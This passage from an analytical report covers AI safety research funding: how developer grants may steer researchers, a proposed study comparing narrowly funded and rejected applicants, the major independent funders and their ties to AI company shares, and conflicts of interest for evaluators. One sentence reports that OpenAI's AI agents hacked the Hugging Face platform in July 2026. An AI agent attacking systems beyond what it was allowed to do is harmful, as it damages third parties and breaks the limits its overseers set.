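The 97% figure counts even a single internship or a scholarship from many years earlier as a tie, and it excludes 16 professors whose funding was unclear. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share would fall to 65%, and the share with direct funding would fall from 58% to 39%.

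Professors who worked on AI ethics were no more likely to have direct funding from technology companies than AI professors in general. This suggests that the companies were funding AI researchers broadly, including some who also wrote about ethics, more than it suggests that they had picked out ethicists to influence. Broad funding could still discourage criticism, because a professor who hopes for a second grant may avoid annoying the company that gave the first.

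These figures count who received money at any point in a career, regardless of the amount, so a professor who won a $20,000 award in 2009 counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on Google. They don't record whether the person was already studying fairness when the money arrived, so they don't show that any professor changed topics. Abdalla and Abdalla infer influence partly from incentives, since a researcher who needs funding has a reason to propose what the funder wants. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't give a value for q.

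Aitken and colleagues describe the same difficulty in studying language researchers. They write that without proof of intent or a counterfactual, it is "exceedingly difficult" to tell whether industry has captured a field or is collaborating with it to mutual benefit. Intent usually becomes known only through lawsuits, but a grant program could build a counterfactual from the start.

### How to measure redirection

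The most practical way to estimate p, q and r is to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If reviewers gave one proposal 7.1 out of 10 and another 7.0, and the money ran out between them, the two applicants were probably much alike before the decision. Differences in their later work are then mostly due to the grant. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Before announcing the results, the program records every applicant's score, earlier publications and current topic. It also asks what they will work on if they are rejected.
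2. After the decisions, researchers who did not select the grantees take the applicants just above and just below the funding line.
3. They follow both groups for about five years, through publications, code, jobs and short surveys, so that people who leave research do not simply disappear from the data.
4. People who don't know who won classify each applicant's work as the call's problem, another safety problem or something outside safety.

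Suppose there are 40 applicants just above the funding cutoff and 40 just below it, and all 40 winners work on the call's problem. Of the 40 who narrowly missed, 16 work on it anyway, 12 work on other safety problems, and 12 have left safety or never entered it. The narrow losers show what the winners would probably have done without the grant, so p is 0.4 and q and r are 0.3 each, as in the first example.

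Myers measured what grants produced by comparing winning and losing applicants over five years, using how far each proposal fell from the funding line. His data included 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 to open competitions. Much of his method would transfer to AI safety, including the algorithm that scores how similar a scientist's later papers are to their earlier ones.

The number of applicants would be harder to match. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be more than 20 percentage points either way, so a program that raised the share working on its problem from 40% to 55% might appear to have no effect. Several programs would have to pool their records to detect a change of that size.

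The Alignment Project is probably the best existing candidate, because 41 of its applicants were shortlisted but not funded. Its mix of disciplines would help show whether unsuccessful economists and mathematicians went back to their old fields. UK AISI would have to share its scores, and a funder's priorities may have moved some proposals above others.

This design would also give a biased estimate if writing a proposal led some rejected applicants to take up the call's topic. The study would count their later work on it as something that would have happened anyway, so it would overestimate p and underestimate how far the program steers people. Adding a third group of researchers with similar records who never applied could help. They may have been less interested in the topic to begin with, so the true value of p would probably lie between the estimates from rejected applicants and non-applicants.

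The comparison also applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. The strongest applicants may have had several other offers, so their p could be higher, and a program that funded only them might redirect almost nobody. To learn about a wider range of applicants, a funder could hold a lottery among all the proposals its reviewers consider good enough. The funder would give up some control over which projects it supported, and the reviewers might object to their rankings being ignored.

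Even without a lottery, a developer could easily start by adding one question to its application form, asking what applicants will do if they are rejected. Applicants might exaggerate how much they need the money, but the developer could check their answers two years later against what rejected applicants actually did.

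## Independent funders: their scale and their ties to AI companies

When a developer rejects researchers, their next step depends on who else funds the field. As foundations and public bodies spend more on AI safety, a given project is more likely to have been funded anyway, so a developer's list of topics has less effect on what researchers study. Independent funders are growing quickly, but much of the money they expect over the next few years will come from shares in AI companies.

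### Annual spending

The largest independent funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

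By comparison, the seven developer-backed grant programs used in the earlier estimate of redirected effort announced about $78 million in funding over three years. Coefficient's total also includes spending on things other than research, but even a tenth of $1 billion would be more than $78 million.

The other independent funders are much smaller. The table combines figures from Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, with estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants.

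| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B | 226 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $34M | $20–40M | 89 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | None |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3M a year | About $3M a year | Unknown |

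Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The bulletin's figure for Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, is based on doubling the growth of the first six months. Its figure for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate of how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes would go to AI safety. UK AISI, a public body, has about $36 million for the Alignment Project, but not all of it is public money.

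By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient provided almost three quarters of the listed money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. The real concentration may be greater, because some funders share donors. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans to give $20 million in 2026, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Coefficient is trying to broaden its donor base. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university center on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

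### Support for whole organizations

Developers mostly pay for a project or a person's time, while independent funders often support a whole organization and let its leaders decide what to study. Nearly all the awards in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* are for "general support." If a group with general support decides its topic is a dead end, it can move to another without asking the funder.

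Coefficient's grants are also getting larger and cover several years. In 2026 its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The Redwood grant alone is nearly as large as the $78 million for the seven developer-backed programs. In 2025 Coefficient's public grants averaged about $1.8 million, while those of Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund averaged just under $400,000.

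The Long-Term Future Fund gives much smaller sums, usually $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. It made 141 payments averaging $38,000 in the 11 months to March 2024, according to the fund's report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. One researcher, Joshua Clymer, received $1,500 to rent chips for a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones, which they often did not.

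The same fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. His team published results with sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal signals into parts that people can interpret. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. An independent funder may therefore end up training a company's future staff, as the companies' own fellowships do.

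### How independent funders choose

In the period of that report, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19%. The AI Safety Fund accepted about one in ten in its latest round, and the Alignment Project accepted 7.5%. These rates are a poor measure of generosity, since a funder can approve a request for $1,500 more easily than one for £450,000. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do not appear to publish acceptance rates.

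The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an unusual method called the S-process:

1. Each of twelve evaluators estimates, for every application, how much good additional money would do at different funding levels. The first $100,000 for a small group might do far more good than the next.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their estimates.
3. Tallinn sets how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software simulates how the money would flow.
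4. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

The method lets a minority of enthusiastic evaluators get a proposal funded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, was recommended for $1.6 million in 2025. The six evaluators on the main track contributed only $46,000 of that, and three on a separate track contributed the rest. The Long-Term Future Fund also leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. Funders that work this way can support ideas that would probably lose a majority vote.

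Coefficient relies more on its own staff's judgment. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, one of its grantmakers describes three kinds of grant. Some start as outside proposals, which often involve "creative steering and reshaping by the investigator." Others renew support for existing grantees. For the third kind, Coefficient's staff identify a gap in the field, find a founder and help them start an organization to fill it. This takes so much time that Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make room.

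An independent funder can therefore steer researchers more strongly than a developer's call for proposals does. Coefficient may choose the topic, outline the organization and recruit the person to run it. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient doesn't sell a chatbot, but if a handful of its staff misjudge which gaps matter, they could misdirect more research than any developer's program in the table at the start of this account.

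A reader who had evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund challenged the recruitment post, asking why several good organizations still needed funds if Coefficient had more money than it could place. The grantmaker replied that some of them wanted a wider range of funders, some could not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for staff to assess them. The reply suggests that organizations now lack funds partly because there are too few grantmakers.

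Independent funders generally disclose more about who receives their grants than OpenAI did with its Fast Grants, though not consistently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes most of its awards with the recipient, the amount and the track that recommended it. Coefficient has a public grants database, but the bulletin could not determine how much it gave in unpublished AI safety grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023–24 report, 25 grantees chose to remain anonymous and another 13 asked for no public report. The fund has not published a payout report for a long time.

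### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Geoffrey Irving and others from UK AISI had founded the nonprofit the month before. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet," according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is about 21 times the $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, and twice the combined budget of the seven developer-backed programs.

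According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs. Even the base exceeds the $78 million. Anthropic's $200 million economics fund is larger than the whole grant, but it will support many projects, none mainly about technical alignment.

The money gives Resolution choices that a fellow with four months and a company mentor does not have. Resolution chose its own problem, how to become much more confident that an AI system is aligned. If alignment is hard, it also wants to find evidence of that, which would be unwelcome to a company about to release a model.

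Resolution can also employ theorists and experimenters together for long enough to build on each other's work. It plans to pay well above normal nonprofit and academic salaries, though it will not match the equity that frontier developers offer. It will spend part of its budget on computing, both for AI systems that help with mathematical arguments and for small and medium-sized experiments. A small part will go to other researchers and to services shared across the field, so Resolution will become a minor funder.

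Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, so the work could end if Coefficient doesn't renew the grant. Resolution also wants AI systems to do some of the research, and if the best ones belong to frontier developers, some of Coefficient's money will go to those companies as fees.

The grant may also add less research than its size suggests. An Anthropic fellow costs $380,000 per person-year, and at that rate $108 million would pay for about 280 person-years, over four times what the whole fellowship has funded so far. But Irving and his colleagues already worked on alignment at UK AISI, so some of those years will go to continuing that work. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient approved another, $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, 12 days after first discussing it. Few researchers who can get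 funding decisions that quickly need to study a developer's call for proposals.

### Money from AI company shares

Most of the large new sums in philanthropy come from the companies whose models safety researchers study. The table lists the main documented sources. The owners of this money can spend it on any cause, and none has promised a specific share to AI safety.

| Source | Value | Who decides how to spend it |
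|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | About $130B | The foundation, which also appoints OpenAI's board |
| 80% of the Anthropic co-founders' shares | $112B at the listing price | The seven co-founders |
| 5% of Anthropic's shares, for its public benefit fund | About $75B at the listing valuation | Anthropic, which will own the fund |
| Anthropic employees' gifts | Unknown | Each employee |
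| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake in Anthropic | Undisclosed | An unnamed nonprofit |

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to an AI company of any funder in the earlier table. It is legally separate from OpenAI's own grant programs, but it controls the company, depends on it for its wealth, and has an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, in charge of its safety grants.

Coefficient's tie is looser. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Other funders also invested early. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) among the others. These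 2021 investments do not show what each funder holds now.

The funders also have personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's co-founders and many of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. The movement also shaped Coefficient and several other funders.

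Anthropic has encouraged its staff to give by matching their donations, and it matches gifts of shares with more shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early employees could have their donations matched three to one and that about half of all staff take part in matching. But little of this money had reached nonprofits by the end of November 2026. Anthropic had only just listed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

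#### Where the $40 billion figure comes from

In September 2026, Berger gave an estimate of how much philanthropy might gain from AI wealth. If Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares as planned and donors spent 10% of their assets each year, he said, the result would be in the region of $40 billion a year. The interview is in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger was using a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets:

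annual giving = assets × share spent each year = $370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

The result depends heavily on both numbers. If donors spent 5% a year, they would give $18.5 billion. If their shares also lost half their value, the figure would fall to about $9 billion. Anthropic's listing has met part of Berger's first condition, but nobody can yet know how fast its new millionaires will give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

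The $40 billion would also go to every kind of cause, including global health and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* suggests that AI safety might receive about $5 billion a year if Ransohoff is right. That is an eighth of Berger's total, but more than philanthropists had given to the field in total up to mid-2026.

### Who pays the evaluators

These ties matter most for organizations that judge the companies, because an evaluator may have to tell the public that a model is safe to release based on evidence the public cannot see. When a theorist has a grant from an Anthropic shareholder, other theorists can still check whether the theorist's proofs are correct.

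Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside review of developers' safety claims and says that reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, pointed out a difficulty. Many employees belong to the same social circles as the likely reviewers, and could become a major source of donations to them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes the remark and compares how nonprofits handle such gifts. (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet.)

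METR, which evaluates frontier models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees, who were already numerous and about to become much richer.

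*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, considers what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it. The title refers to a situation in which everyone acts reasonably but nobody wants the result. An engineer who gives half her shares to a safety evaluator is being generous, and the evaluator is right to want more staff. But after a thousand such gifts, the evaluator might depend on them so heavily that it could not withstand a scandal at the engineer's company.

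#### The critics

Bak-Coleman (2026) published the most detailed case against the evaluators, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, in late November. He criticized the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that had called in an open letter for "embedded evaluators" to be meaningfully independent. These evaluators would work inside AI companies, somewhat as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants.

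Bak-Coleman traced the money and careers behind the twelve members and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. One evaluator's chief executive, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity funded by their investors paid for the inspectors. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

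He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual conduct is beside the point because the public must be able to trust the whole structure, and putting another nonprofit between investor and evaluator may not be enough for that.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. A donor could not answer the criticism about handing over the future by selling shares, because it concerns the movement's beliefs.

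#### How good are the replies?

Moving shares to a charity prevents the donor from getting richer when they rise, but the charity's budget can still grow with them. If the nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake keeps the shares and funds safety research, it will have more to give when Anthropic does well. Selling the shares and holding cash or a broad mix of investments would remove that link, but the public cannot check whether the nonprofit has done so because it is unnamed.

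A former employee who sells their equity no longer has a financial interest in the company, but may still have friends there and hope to return. Those ties are common in any small technical field. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would leave few people able to evaluate a frontier model. It would also have excluded Irving, who is now one of the more pointed critics of how developers choose research.

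Some of this money goes to groups that challenge the companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on safety; $1.1 million for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behavior in AI systems; and $1.6 million for MIRI. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and its grantmaker wants to fund a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors.

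Some of those grants guaranteed less than their totals because they included pledges to match outside donations, which the recipient would get only if other donors gave. These pledges came to $1.39 million for MIRI and $928,000 for Palisade. The fund wanted the pledges to bring in other donors and make organizations less dependent on it. That is a reasonable answer to critics of concentrated funding, but organizations critical of AI companies still had to raise outside donations to receive the full amount.

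Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a campaign to pause AI development, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." The refusal is consistent with her explanation, but also with a belief that protest campaigns are a poor use of money. Bak-Coleman questions whether people can trust the evaluators. He does not identify any evaluation that a funder softened, but his argument would still have some force if all the evaluators' reports had been accurate.

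### An investor's interests and a company's

A company that chooses research topics about its own product and a donor who owns shares in AI companies both have a conflict of interest, but the two conflicts are likely to lead to different funding choices.

If jailbreaks often work on a company's chatbot, the company has a reason to fund a fix that suits its own systems. A donor with shares in many AI companies has no particular interest in fixing that chatbot. She gains if the industry grows, so she might avoid funding campaigns to halt it. But she loses money if a disaster turns the public against AI, so she has a financial reason to fund research on catastrophic risks, including those that no single company can fix.

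A donor whose whole fortune is in Anthropic falls somewhere between them. He has no say over product plans, but he might prefer an evaluator that is harder on OpenAI. Redwood Research's best-known recent work raises a similar concern. OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyze how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, whose main donors had backed Anthropic, but there is no sign that this funding affected the analysis. A stronger test of independence would be an equally serious investigation of Anthropic by a group that expects gifts from Anthropic's staff.

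Tallinn is the clearest case of a donor who does not follow his financial interest. His stated grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Each could reduce the value of an AI company's shares, so these priorities are hard to explain as an attempt to protect whatever investment he still has.

For technical research, a diversified investor is less of a concern than a developer, because the investor gains little from choosing one topic over another. Transformer expects that donors from Anthropic will favor evaluation, alignment research and practical governance over campaigns to slow AI development. If so, the bias would mainly affect which policies get support, and comparing lists of technical topics would not reveal it.

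### When AI shares fall

Stan describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations," meaning that its budget will rise and fall with the value of the companies it examines. In March 2026 Transformer valued the Anthropic co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Eight months later the pledge was worth $112 billion. Its value could fall as quickly, which would leave the donors with less to give, however good their judgment.

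Coefficient is less exposed, because its main donors made their fortune at Facebook, though its parent company, Meta, has also invested heavily in AI. Coefficient is spending quickly partly to prepare organizations for the new donors, since a group needs time to hire before it can use large sums well. This approach is sound if the money arrives, but otherwise groups that have tripled in size will ask the same few funders for renewals at once. Redwood's current grant lasts only two years.

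Something similar happened to safety funders on a smaller scale in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, a large donor to effective altruist causes. Some grantees lost money they had been promised, and others had to return grants. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available, then raised it again when its own cash ran short. The standard peaked around September 2023, so a researcher who applied that month had a worse chance than one with the same proposal a year earlier.

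If Anthropic's shares fell, nonprofits would not face the clawbacks that followed the FTX fraud. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that nobody would reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares. A nonprofit that had already sold its donated shares could keep spending the proceeds, but one that had hired staff based on a pledge could be left without the money to pay them.

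The effect on safety depends on why the shares fall. If investors lose interest because AI progress has stalled, researchers have less to worry about and may have more time. But if competition drives prices down while models continue to improve, the companies might cut their own safety teams just as outside funders have less to give. Researchers would then have to rely on whatever support was left, and the easiest to get might be a developer's research credits, which cost the developer little when its computers are idle.

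Government funding depends less directly on share prices than philanthropy does, and a public body could in theory give more when philanthropists give less. But government funding has its own risks, which affected applicants waiting for the Alignment Project's second round.
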